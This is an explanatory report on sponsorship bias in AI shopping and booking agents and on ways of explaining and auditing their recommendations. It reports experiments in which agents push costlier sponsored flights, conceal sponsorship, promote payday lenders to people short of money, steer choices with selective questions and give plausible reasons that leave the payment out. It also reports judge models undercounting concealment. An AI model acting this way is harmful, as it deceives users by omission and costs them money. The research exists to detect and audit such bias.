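Maier and colleagues quote the original averages as 64.1 per cent for richer customers and 48.6 per cent for poorer ones. The gap was much wider for some models. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues put Gemini 3 Pro at 65 per cent for richer customers and 8 per cent for poorer ones, although their main text gives the second figure as zero. Reasoning widened the gap, raising the rate for richer customers by 17.5 points on average, while the 9-point fall for poorer customers was within the margin of error.

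However, the two groups differed in more than income. The richer customers were mostly travelling for pleasure, to a concert or to see friends, while the poorer ones had urgent problems at home. A model might have been more careful with someone in an emergency, whatever that person earned.

A second experiment varied wealth directly, along with the commission that the website would earn. Wu and colleagues modelled the chance of a sponsored recommendation as

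P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ),

where cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ converts the total into a probability. The β term measures how strongly the model reacts to the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth. An extra $700 is 14 per cent of $5,000 but only 1.4 per cent of $50,000. The γ term measures the reaction to the website's earnings, which would be $135 on a $1,350 ticket at 10 per cent.

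Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but much less consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed how often it recommended the sponsored ticket by at most 7 percentage points. When the customer's wealth rose from $500 to $200,000, the rate went from between 10 and 15 per cent to around 90. Most of that rise came between $500, which was too little to buy the sponsored ticket, and $5,000. The model seems to follow the instruction to favour sponsors unless the customer plainly can't afford the ticket, whatever the operator earns. An auditor who checked only high-commission sales could therefore miss bias in the others.

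When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the more expensive sponsored one in 21.4 per cent of trials on average. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 82.3 per cent.

The replication is less exact than Maier and colleagues claim. They say their estimate of α for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, closely matches the original 0.86. But their estimate is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69 per cent, while the original figures appear to be probabilities, since Claude 4.5 Opus has an α of zero and never chose the sponsored flight in this experiment. If so, the base rates are 86 and 69 per cent, which agree in direction but not closely.

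### Interrupting a purchase, and what the agent leaves out

In the next experiment, the customer asks to book the unsponsored flight. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the agent brought up the sponsored one anyway. If it did, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the agent described that flight more favourably than the one requested, concealed its price, or failed to disclose the sponsorship. The table gives percentages for poorer and then richer customers, with the models reasoning before they answered. The last three columns cover only the replies that brought up the sponsored flight.

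| Model | Brought up sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Concealed price | Concealed sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 / 100 | 93 / 97 | 0 / 0 | 38 / 35 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 / 93 | 18 / 43 | 0 / 1 | 84 / 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 / 93 | 3 / 34 | 0 / 0 | 74 / 65 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56 / 69 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 55 / 31 | 55 / 77 | 29 / 0 | 61 / 76 |
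| Llama 4 Maverick | 53 / 31 | 11 / 16 | 6 / 13 | 83 / 96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 / 86 | 78 / 64 | 90 / 83 | 84 / 86 |

GPT-5.1 interrupted 88 per cent of purchases on average across both customer types and both reasoning settings. The often-quoted 94 per cent is its highest figure. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the paper's text gives rates of 28 per cent for poorer customers and 50 per cent for richer ones, which are lower than those in the table.

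No model did best on every measure. Grok 4.1 Fast always interrupted and nearly always praised the sponsored flight, but it disclosed the sponsorship more often than the other models in the table. Claude 4.5 Opus gave the price and did not oversell the flight, but it never told these customers about the sponsorship. Multiplying the first and last columns gives the rate of undisclosed sponsored interruptions. For poorer customers, that rate is 79 per cent with GPT-5.1, 56 per cent with Claude 4.5 Opus and 38 per cent with Grok 4.1 Fast.

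On average, the models concealed prices in 21 per cent of cases and sponsorship in 65 per cent. Price concealment occurred mostly in weaker models, and reasoning reduced it in some of them. GPT-4o hid the price in about 10 per cent of cases when it reasoned first and in more than half when it answered directly. Concealed sponsorship was common in strong models too. The instructions did not ask the models to hide or disclose sponsors, so an operator can end up with undisclosed advertising without asking for it.

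Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight. The bias was in what the agent brought up, praised and left out, so a shopper who checked every fact in these replies would have found nothing wrong.

The measured rate of concealment depends on which model judges the replies and what text it is given. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini counted concealed sponsorship in 33 and 34 per cent of them, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in only 5 per cent. In an early version of the test, the judge was also given the reasoning of the model being tested. It counted sponsors mentioned there as disclosed, which produced a concealment rate of 3 per cent. The researchers fixed this by showing the judge only what the customer would see. Anyone checking an operator's disclosure figures should ask what text the judge was given and have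 people check a sample.

### Needless and harmful products

A third pair of experiments gave the models a looser instruction, to promote sponsors when they believed it necessary for the user's benefit. In one, the user asked for help with a maths problem and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model tried to solve the problem rather than withhold help to win business for the sponsor. But Grok 4.1 Fast also recommended a study service in 47 per cent of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 per cent. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

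In the other, the user was short of money for something like rent or a relative's insulin, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1 per cent of replies, while every other model that Wu and colleagues report on did so in more than 60 per cent. Maier and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials. The instruction to consider the user's benefit did little to protect these users. GPT-5.1 advertised no study services but often recommended the loans, so an operator can't assume that a model that avoids promoting one kind of product will avoid promoting another.

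Newer models may be more honest, but the evidence is indirect. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, including shopping, in simulated apps and put them under six kinds of pressure, including pressure to favour sponsored options. They compared what each agent told the user with what it had seen and done. Another model judged as deceptive few of GPT-6 Astra's reports and none of the Claude Opus 5 reports on which it reached a verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deceptive reports. These results combine sponsorship with other pressures, such as corrupted files and limits on checking, so a model could score well overall and still fail to mention sponsors.

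### Why a label puts agents off and an instruction wins them over

In ACES, Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to choose a product. Wu and colleagues found that agents promoted sponsored flights at more than twice the price. These results are compatible because the agents received the sponsorship information in different ways.

The agent in ACES was shopping for a person, and the sponsorship tag was part of the page it read. A buyer can reasonably treat such a tag as a warning that the product's prominence was paid for. In the flight experiments, the agent worked for the booking site, and the sponsorship came as an instruction from the operator. Developers commonly train models to give an operator's standing instructions priority over other text, so sponsorship that counts against a product when it appears on a page can count in the product's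 favour when it comes as an instruction.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) distinguishes platform agents, which follow a platform company's business logic, from agent advocates, which serve the user without competing obligations.

The two experiments also differed in models, products and prices, so comparing them cannot show how much of the reversal comes from the role. Measuring that requires an experiment in which only the role changes. According to Jiapeng Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Wadi and Ma ran such an experiment in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), varying the party a shopping agent acts for. They report in their subtitle that assigning a role induces sponsorship bias.

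Telling the agent whose interests to serve also changes how often it recommends the sponsored flight. Maier and colleagues kept the instruction to favour sponsors and added a sentence about whom GPT-4o should serve. Without that sentence, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45 per cent of trials. The rate fell to 26 per cent when it was told to act only for the customer and to 35 per cent when it was told to weigh the interests of the customer and the website equally. It rose to 47 per cent when GPT-4o was told to act only for the website. Because this increase is so small, GPT-4o was probably already behaving much as it would for the website alone.

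Other models did not follow the added sentence as closely. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, the models recommended sponsored flights more frequently, often more than 90 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended them much less often under every version of the sentence, including the one that favoured the company. An operator that adds "act in the customer's best interest" to the instructions therefore needs to test whether the sentence works on the model it uses.

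Shoppers can ask the agent to drop its booking-site persona and act as an independent travel adviser. When Maier and colleagues tested this, sponsored recommendations by the open-weight models fell on average from 46.9 to 20.1 per cent, but Gemma 4 E4B did not improve at all. Changing the role leaves the operator's instruction in place, so the agent may play the adviser and still favour sponsors. Asking first for a neutral comparison table worked far better.

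### Steering by what the agent asks

An operator can steer the choice by having the agent ask about features on which the sponsored product does well, as with the question about noise cancelling. The recommender then needs no instruction about sponsors.

Li built a small artificial test of this selective questioning. In one case, two pairs of headphones cost 103 and 114. On a scale of 0 to 10, the cheaper pair scores 9 on one feature, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life, while the more expensive pair scores 4, 10 and 6. The agent asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" It never asks about the first feature, where the cheaper pair is much better.

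Now take two simulated shoppers. The first puts a weight of 0.68 on the first feature, 0.22 on comfort and 0.10 on battery life. The second swaps the first two weights. Both care more about comfort than battery life, so both truthfully answer "wearing comfort", and the recommender picks the dearer pair for both. Li scores each purchase by multiplying the weights by the product's scores (divided by 10), adding up, and subtracting 1/400 for each unit of price above the cheaper pair. For the first shopper the cheaper pair is worth

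0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.76,

and the dearer pair 0.525. For the second shopper the values are 0.53 and 0.801. The conversation is identical, word for word, but the recommendation is right for one shopper and wrong for the other. An outsider who reads the transcript has no way to tell which shopper was talking.

The full experiment compared three versions of the question, all generated by a model called gpt-6-sol. The first was neutral. For the second, mildly commercial version, the model was told that the platform would benefit if the sponsored product won, but also to stay helpful. For the third, targeted version, it was explicitly told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's. A separate recommender then chose a product without being told which one had a sponsor.

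Across 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time after neutral questions and 70 per cent after targeted ones. The targeted questions led to a worse purchase in 12 cases and a better one in none. The mild version of the targeted questions changed no choices and still covered both features that mattered in 39 of the 40 cases. A second language model made the same choices from the same answers, and the targeted questions shifted the choices of a simple statistical rule about as much. The bias therefore came from the information the recommender received, and a better recommender would not have removed it.

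An agent that questions shoppers selectively can also pass a test of its stated reason. "I chose these because you said comfort matters most" can be a faithful explanation, since the answer about comfort did produce the choice. Li had another model review 20 of the targeted conversations, and it rated the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answers in all of them, including five where the shopper did noticeably worse than they could have. It also flagged, in all 20, that the question had missed the main trade-off. An auditor should therefore examine the questions as well as the answers, and check whether the questions allow each leading product's strengths to affect the choice.

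The experiment shows that this kind of steering is possible, but it doesn't measure how often real agents do it. Li invented the shoppers, their weights and the scoring. All the product categories share one template, in which each product has one strength and the agent asks one question. Only the version with explicit orders did any harm. A real conversation has several questions, and a shopper may volunteer the missing preference or look at the other product. But an operator could also apply slight pressure over many questions, which Li did not test.

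### When a paid recommendation could suit the shopper

Operators can argue that payment need not make a recommendation bad. The sponsor's product is sometimes the best one, as it was in 16 of Li's 40 cases. A shopper may also be glad to hear of an alternative they had not considered, and advertising can pay for an assistant that people would otherwise have to buy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a platform depends on satisfied users in the long term, so it has a reason not to recommend poor products. Operators can also cite experiments with people, which Li summarises. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that a persuasive agent made people much more likely to choose sponsored e-books, with no significant fall in how many preferred keeping the book to receiving a dollar.

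The flight experiments do not refute this argument, because they made the sponsored option plainly worse. They show that many models will promote a bad deal when asked to, but they do not test how the same models would treat a sponsor with a competitive product.

To support the argument, an operator would have to run the same requests with and without the sponsorship and show that the sponsored recommendations meet shoppers' criteria at least as well as the unsponsored ones. The test should include requests where the sponsor's product is clearly inferior, since an agent that still recommends it is serving the sponsor. The operator would also have to compare results within each group of shoppers, because an average could hide losses for one group behind gains for another. The same test should cover the questions the agent asks, because the operator could otherwise get a good result by using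 them to shape shoppers' criteria.

To work, the disclosure would also need to appear with the recommendation, and shoppers would need to notice it and see the rival's price. Even then, discounting the praise for a dominated product such as B does not make it a better deal.

An operator that met these conditions would have less to sell to sponsors. Sponsorship could change the agent's choice only when the products were about equally good for the shopper, or when the agent would otherwise have overlooked a product that suited the shopper at least as well. A sponsor with a good but little-known product might pay for that, but a sponsor whose product would lose a fair comparison would have no reason to.

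## Choosing an explanation, and what each kind leaves out

An operator that wants to explain its recommendations must first decide what the explanation is for. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists seven aims. The table illustrates them with invented lines about the earbuds.

| Aim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "B is first because of its rating, its price and a payment from its maker." |
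| Scrutability | Let users correct the system | "I assumed you want noise cancelling. Is that right?" |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | "We compared eight pairs for you." |
| Effectiveness | Help people choose well | "B cancels noise, but A is cheaper and better rated." |
| Persuasiveness | Get people to try or buy | "You'll love B's rich sound." |
| Efficiency | Help people choose faster | "Best for commuting." |
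| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | "Here's a pair for your morning run." |

These aims can conflict. An explanation that praises B sells it best by leaving out A, but a shopper needs to know about A to choose well. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what people think of the system once they see how it works. A shopper who learns that the agent ranked B first because of a payment may trust it less, and with good reason.

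Tintarev and Masthoff measured effectiveness by having people rate an item from its explanation, try it and rate it again. The less the rating changed, the better the explanation had prepared them. In an experiment with cameras, where people read customer reviews instead of trying the camera, explanations tailored to the features each person cared about scored 3.27 out of 7 for satisfaction, against 2.38 for untailored ones. But people's ratings changed by 1.88 points after a tailored explanation and only 1.14 after an untailored one, so people preferred the explanations that prepared them less well. In a later experiment, where people watched real short films, tailored and untailored explanations were about equal on both measures.

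Balog and Radlinski (2020) found much less conflict between the aims when they asked people for their opinions in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*. Crowd workers recommended films to strangers and wrote each explanation with one of the seven aims in mind. The recipients' scores for all seven aims tended to rise and fall together, though transparency and scrutability were the most distinct. When people judged one film at a time, a neutral plot summary that gave no reason for the recommendation averaged 3.24 out of 4 for trust, almost level with the best group. The summary scored lowest for transparency, at 2.76, and explanations written to win trust scored lowest for trust. Each group had only about 30 ratings, so small differences mean little.

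The two results are compatible because shoppers' opinions of an explanation don't show how well they choose after reading it. An operator that relied on satisfaction surveys could easily miss a conflict between those opinions and the choices shoppers make. Someone checking for bias needs explanations that are transparent and effective, and shoppers' ratings are weak evidence of either quality.

### A ranking with a payment in it

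To compare kinds of explanation, we need a choice whose causes we know. Suppose the earbuds shop ranks products by this invented formula:

score = 4 × rating − 0.05 × price + 2.5 × paid,

where "paid" is 1 for a sponsored product and 0 otherwise. B scores 18 − 4 + 2.5 = 16.5 and A scores 18.4 − 2.5 = 15.9, so B comes first. Without the payment B would fall to 14.0 and lose to A. A faithful explanation of B's first place therefore has to mention the payment.

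### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. A widely used method, SHAP, does this with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its members. Start with an average product and change its features to B's one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. The order of the changes can matter, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average effect over all possible orders:

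φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S have B's values and the rest vary as they do across the catalogue. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S change before i does.

Our formula simply adds its terms, so the order makes no difference. Each contribution is the feature's weight times the gap between B's value and the average. Suppose the average rating is 4.2, the average price is $70 and one listing in eight is paid (all invented). B's contributions are then

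- rating: 4 × (4.5 − 4.2) = +1.2
- price: −0.05 × (80 − 70) = −0.5
- payment: 2.5 × (1 − 0.125) ≈ +2.2

Added to the average score of 13.6, these give 16.5. "Highly rated" is true, and the rating did help B, but the payment contributed nearly twice as much. The same calculation for A shows more:

| | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +1.6 | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Price | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
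| Payment | −0.3 | +2.2 | +2.5 |
| Total above average | +2.3 | +2.9 | +0.6 |

A shopper who saw only B's column might conclude that B's rating helped put it first. The rating raised B's score relative to the average pair, but it counted against B in the comparison with A. Attribution for a single product explains why B scored well, but the shopper usually wants to know why B ranked above A.

The operator can also change the attribution without changing the ranking. Suppose the shop gives the bonus of 2.5 only to paid products rated 4.4 or higher. A and B keep their scores. The attribution starts from an unpaid pair with an average rating and price. If the rating changes first, it adds 1.2 and the payment then adds 2.5. If the payment changes first, it adds nothing because the rating is still too low. The rating then adds 3.7. Averaging the two orders gives the rating 2.45 and the payment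 1.25, compared with 1.2 and 2.5 under the original rule from the same starting point. The rating now looks like the main reason for B's position, although B would still lose to A without the payment.

Attribution can miss the payment if the payment is part of an input with a name like "partner quality", or if a separate program adds the bonus after the scoring. An auditor therefore needs to know what every input contains and whether anything adjusts the scores later.

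LIME, another attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. For our ranking it would recover the weights 4, −0.05 and 2.5, provided the copies varied the payment. If they varied only the words of the listing, LIME could not reveal the payment's effect. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that such methods take too much computation to scale well to the largest language models.

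### Attention weights

When a language model makes the choice, there is no short formula to take apart, and some researchers have looked at its attention weights instead. Attention is the step in which the model combines information from different words in its input. In simplified form, its output is

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …,

where each v carries information from one word or phrase and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. An attention explanation highlights the phrases with the largest weights.

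But a large weight on a phrase that carries little information has little effect. In an invented example, "excellent reviews" has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1, while "sponsoring partner" has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2.0. Multiplying weight by value gives contributions of 0.06 and 0.40. The highlighting would emphasize the reviews, although the sponsorship contributed more than six times as much. Real models repeat this step many times, and later steps can amplify or cancel earlier contributions.

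Attention weights can still suggest what to test. An attention map might show heavy weight on an instruction such as "prefer partner brands", but only if it covers the whole input, including the operator's standing instructions, and not just the product listing. Outsiders usually can't make either kind of map, because the companies behind most commercial models don't release the models' inner workings.

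### Past purchases and paths through a graph

"Because you bought X" usually comes from a record of what customers buy together. One common measure of similarity between two products divides the number of people who bought both by the square root of the product of their separate numbers of buyers. Suppose 400 customers bought the shopper's phone, 100 bought B and 60 bought both (invented numbers). The similarity is

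60 / √(400 × 100) = 0.30.

If 225 customers bought A and 90 bought both A and the phone, A's similarity is 90 / √(400 × 225), which is also 0.30. "Because you bought this phone" would then support A as well as it supports B, and a bonus for sponsors could determine which one the agent recommends without appearing in the explanation.

Tintarev and Masthoff give Amazon's "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought" as an example of transparency, since it exposes the data behind a recommendation. It also helps with scrutability, because a shopper who bought a phone as a gift can see at once why the recommendation is wrong. But even a faithful explanation of this kind can leave out the effect of old advertising. If another product's maker paid last year for a place on the phone's page, the resulting sales raise that product's similarity score today.

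A knowledge graph extends the idea from purchases to a network of people, products, brands and features. The explanation is a path through this network. For example, a path might link the shopper to the phone they bought, the phone to an audio format it supports, and the format to product B, which also supports it. Wang and colleagues describe language models trained to generate such paths, and warn that gaps and errors in the graph easily degrade the explanations. Even a correct path shows only that a connection exists. Product A may support the same format, and if the graph leaves out who pays whom, no path can include the payment.

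Mehta (2026), in *MATRAG*, uses several cooperating agents, all running on GPT-4, to build explanations from a graph. One agent scores products by combining similar users' preferences, the match with the shopper's tastes and a language model's own prediction. It also writes out its reasoning, which another agent turns into an explanation. Mehta then calculates a "faithfulness" score, the share of the explanation's claims that follow from the retrieved facts or the written reasoning. "B has a rating of 4.5" would count as faithful, because the rating is among the retrieved facts. An explanation made up entirely of such true statements could score 100 per cent even if none of them had affected the ranking. The score is a useful check against invented facts, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation names what produced the choice.

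### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. It uses the same idea as a counterfactual test, except that the operator's system picks which change to report. In our ranking B leads A by 0.6 points, so A would have come first if

- B had cost more than $92
- B's rating had been below 4.35
- A had cost less than $38
- nobody had paid to promote B.

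All four statements are true. An operator could report only the third, "A would have come first at under $38", which makes the agent sound careful about price and leaves the payment out.

Systems often look for the smallest change that would have altered the recommendation. But changes such as $12, 0.15 of a rating point and the cancellation of an advertising contract have no natural common scale, so the result depends on the scale the designer picks. It is safer to fix the question in advance and always report whether the product would still have come first without any payment. If a language model chooses the product, answering that question requires running the model repeatedly.

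Counterfactuals can also vary what the agent assumes about the shopper. "If noise cancelling didn't matter to you, I would have chosen A" reveals an assumption the shopper may want to correct, and it shows how that assumption affected the recommendation more directly than any other kind of explanation does.

### Reasons written by a language model

Most shopping agents write a reason in ordinary prose. This is the most flexible kind of explanation because a language model can mention anything in its input, including the operator's instructions. Sometimes it does, as when models in the flight-booking experiments disclosed the sponsorship.

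Herrewijnen and colleagues call a model's explanations of its own choices highly plausible but "questionably faithful", and give three grounds for doubt. A model generates its explanation in the same way as its choice, and has no separate record of how it chose. Asking for an explanation can itself change the choice. Models also tend to agree with the people they talk to, and can produce a coherent rationale for a wrong answer. These doubts don't prove that a given reason is false, and counterfactual tests are needed to determine whether it is.

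A written reason can also be one-sided without being false. Wang and colleagues explain that developers often train language models on a user's data to make explanations more personal. A model trained this way may stress an item's good points, because people find them appealing, and play down the bad ones. As with the sponsored flights, checking each stated fact would not reveal what is missing.

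### Systems that imitate reviews, and what FIRE does instead

Researchers who wanted recommenders to explain their recommendations in natural language needed examples of good explanations, and millions of customer reviews were available. Many therefore trained systems to generate the review a user would write about the recommended item, and used that review as the explanation. This training rewards text for resembling the real review, whether or not it matches the recommender's reasons. Reviewers could not have supplied those reasons, because they wrote about using the product and didn't know how the system ranked it.

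Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, ran several of these systems on hotels, films and restaurants. For hotels, the systems often repeated lines such as "the pool is nice" for different guests and different hotels. For five of the six versions tested on the hotel data, at most 30 per cent of the outputs were unique, compared with 98 per cent of real reviews. Sani and colleagues conclude that in many cases the text is only loosely connected to the recommender's decision. Some of these systems do learn to predict the rating and the text together, but a shopper cannot tell which parts of the text reflect the decision.

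Standard measures of text quality can hide the problem, because they score how closely the output resembles a reference text. Sani and colleagues scrambled the sentence "I loved the spacious rooms and the beautiful city view" into "The beautiful rooms and spacious city view love I". The scrambled version scored 0.94 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning.

In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) tested six explanation systems on five categories of Amazon products. They used a language model to break each review into single statements, such as "the material feels cheap", and checked whether the generated explanations agreed with them. The systems scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is in meaning to a reference text, but on average the reviews supported only 4 to 33 per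 cent of the statements in the explanations, depending on the system and category. This standard is strict, because a correct statement about a feature that the reviewer never mentioned counts as unsupported. It also measures agreement with the user's opinion rather than with the system's decision, so even a perfect score would not show that an explanation was faithful.

FIRE, the system that Sani and colleagues propose, uses reviews as data about people and products instead of as model answers. It works in three steps:

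1. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini in the 2025 experiments, reads past reviews and lists what each user needs and what each item offers. The system groups similar phrases into categories such as "cleanliness" and counts how often each category comes up and with what ratings.
2. A conventional program that combines many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the user will like the item, dislike it or feel neutral.
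3. SHAP finds the categories that most influenced the prediction. The language model receives their names and the prediction, and writes an explanation of 20 to 30 words using at most five of them.

The predictions were about as accurate as those of the review-imitating systems, so this transparency sacrificed little accuracy. Sani and colleagues also checked how often an explanation gave the same user need and the same item feature as the user's real review. For films on Amazon, FIRE matched the need in 57 per cent of cases and the feature in 50 per cent. The figures were 24 and 13 per cent for PETER, a typical review-imitating system, and 48 and 36 per cent for PRAG, which retrieves passages from real reviews. On restaurants, PRAG matched the item feature slightly more often than FIRE, although the paper describes FIRE as consistently ahead. This test also uses reviews as its standard,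 the practice Sani and colleagues set out to replace. The better argument for FIRE's faithfulness is that its explanations start from the SHAP values.

That argument covers only the prediction of whether a user will like an item. If the earbuds shop used FIRE and then added 2.5 points for sponsors, the SHAP values would be accurate but would leave out the payment, because FIRE has no input for it. To include it, the operator would have to run SHAP on the final score, with the payment as an input, and make sure that the text named the payment clearly.

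The wording step can introduce errors as well. In FIRE, the language model is instructed to link a user's need to an item's feature, but SHAP supplies only the factors, not the link. Sani and colleagues report a failure in which the text presents spacious bathrooms as meeting the user's expectations of food variety. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn more generally that a language model may leave out causes or add new ones when it puts a faithful attribution into words. They recommend using a fixed output format and checking the text against the attribution.

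Other designs tie the explanation to the recommendation differently. *From latent factors to language* (2025) starts with a recommender that is interpretable by design and uses a language model to describe its factors. RecPIE, the system in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025), generates reasons why a person might like a place on Google Maps, feeds them to the recommender as input, and rewards the reasons that improve its predictions. Its accuracy was 1.7 to 3.6 per cent higher than that of the best of 21 other methods.

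RecPIE's explanation comes before the prediction, so it can influence the result, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the prediction also depends on other inputs, including the person's past visits, so the explanation may not have decided the outcome. The training rewards reasons that predict what the person will like, but it does not reward identifying an operator's reason for promoting a place.

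### Comparison tables

A comparison table lists several products against the same criteria and leaves the conclusion to the shopper. It makes no claim about why the agent chose B, so it cannot be unfaithful in the way that a stated reason can. For the earbuds, two columns are enough:

| | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | 4.6 |
| B (recommended) | $80 | 4.5 |

The shopper can see that A is better on both criteria without knowing anything about the ranking formula. This is true whatever the source of the bias, including a preference picked up in training or a mistake by a weak model, as long as A is in the table. This is also why asking for a neutral table first protected customers so well in Maier and colleagues' experiments.

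Whoever builds the table can still bias it through the choice of rows and columns. With columns for noise cancelling, battery life and colour, B might look better than A. An agent that asks only about the sponsored product's strengths creates a similar bias. The table should therefore always include the shopper's criteria as columns, and its figures should come directly from the product data, not from a language model's summary. A table also can't show what caused a bad recommendation, so an operator that wants to fix the problem needs another kind of explanation as well.

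### Products that never reached the ranking

Suppose a ninth pair of earbuds, C, costs $45 and has a rating of 4.8. Our formula would give it 16.95 points, enough to beat B even with the payment. But the agent never retrieved C, perhaps because the shop that sells it blocks the agent's software, so the formula never scored it. Changing C's price or rating would not change the ranking, so an attribution or counterfactual explanation of that ranking cannot show that C was left out. The comparison table has no row for C, and the averages behind the Shapley values don't include it.

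An operator could use this to keep the bias out of the explanation. Suppose it removes A at retrieval, because A's maker is not a partner, and deletes the payment from the formula. B then wins with 14.0 points, assuming the other six pairs score less. Among the seven remaining products, B's rating contributes +1.4 and its price −0.4. "Highly rated" is now a faithful explanation of the ranking, but the shopper still pays $30 more than for A and gets a pair with a lower rating.

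Retrieval usually removes nearly every product before the ranking. Mehta's system ranks a pool of 100 candidates, and its largest catalogue has 63,001 electronic products, so fewer than two in every thousand are ranked. Operators have a good reason to use a short list. Wang and colleagues explain that a language model that can name any product may invent one, and that giving it a fixed list of real products makes this less likely. The list has to be short because a model can read only so much text at once.

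Explaining retrieval requires a record of which products the system dropped and which rule dropped them. A list of thousands of products would be useless to a shopper, but a short note could help, such as "I searched four shops, and two others block me" (an invented example). An auditor can also put a dropped product back and run the ranking again.

No single kind of explanation covers every stage, so an operator needs a combination. A comparison table helps the shopper choose, a fixed counterfactual shows whether payment decided the ranking, and a retrieval record covers what the other two miss. The table below shows which biases each kind can reveal if the operator computes the explanation honestly and shows it in full.

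| Explanation | Wrong assumptions or slanted questions | Retrieval | Ranking or selection | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Because you bought X" | Yes, if it relies on an irrelevant purchase | No | No, because a rival may fit equally well | No |
| Feature attribution | Only if the assumption is an input | No | Yes, if payment is an input and nothing changes the score later | No |
| Attention weights | Only as a hint | No | Only as a hint, with access to the model | No |
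| Path through a knowledge graph | Yes, if the path starts from a wrong fact | No | No, because a rival may have a similar path | No |
| Counterfactual explanation | Yes, if it varies the shopper's preferences | Only if it restores dropped products | Yes, if it varies the payment | No |
| Reason written by a language model | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes, but unreliably | No, and it may be the source of the bias |
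| Text that imitates reviews | No | No | No | No, and it may be the source of the bias |
| Comparison table | Only if it includes the shopper's own criteria | No | Shows a worse choice but not its cause | Yes, where the figures contradict the praise |

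## Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

An experimenter can test whether a stated reason, such as "for its excellent reviews", is the real one by comparing how often a cue changes the agent's choice with how often the agent's reasons mention that cue.

### Counting the reasons that leave out the cue

The test extends the randomised experiments that show whether a cue changes the choice:

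1. Run the counterfactual test in pairs, making each request once with the cue and once without it.
2. Collect the stated reason in both halves of each pair, since asking for one can itself change the choice.
3. Mark which reasons name the cue, using a rule written down beforehand.
4. Compare that count with the number of choices the cue changed.

Suppose an experimenter runs 200 pairs for the earbuds (all numbers are invented). The agent chooses B 80 times without the sponsor cue and 130 times with it. It mentions the sponsorship in its reasons for 20 of those 130 choices.

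The agent chose B 130 times with the sponsorship cue and 80 times without it, so the cue caused at least 130 − 80 = 50 choices. Only 20 of the 130 reasons mention the sponsorship. Even if all 20 were given for choices the cue caused, at least 30 such choices came with a reason that did not mention it. The agent therefore acknowledged the sponsorship in at most 20 in 50, or 40 per cent, of the choices the cue caused. The totals do not show that the other 110 reasons, 85 per cent of the 130, are all unfaithful. In many of those cases the agent may have chosen B even without the sponsorship, and a reason that omits it could then be faithful.

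The number of silent cases could be higher, because the cue may also have led the agent not to choose B in some runs. If B lost 10 choices this way, it must have gained 60 for a net gain of 50, and at least 40 of those 60 would be silent. The figure of 50 is also subject to sampling error. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 15.5 to 34.5 percentage points, or 31 to 69 choices. At the low end of that range, there would still be 11 silent cases.

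An agent can also cite something that made no difference to its choice. Suppose it cites B's reviews in 110 of its 130 reasons. The experimenter then lowers B's rating from 4.5 to 4.2, and the agent still chooses B about 130 times. At least across that range, the rating did not decide the choice, so "excellent reviews" is a plausible explanation but not a faithful one.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated a version of this test for decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model reads some of the applications and proposes factors that might matter, then edits each application to strengthen or weaken one factor. Only the pairs in which the decision changed provide evidence. If b pairs changed in one direction and c in the other, McNemar's test computes

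(b − c)² / (b + c).

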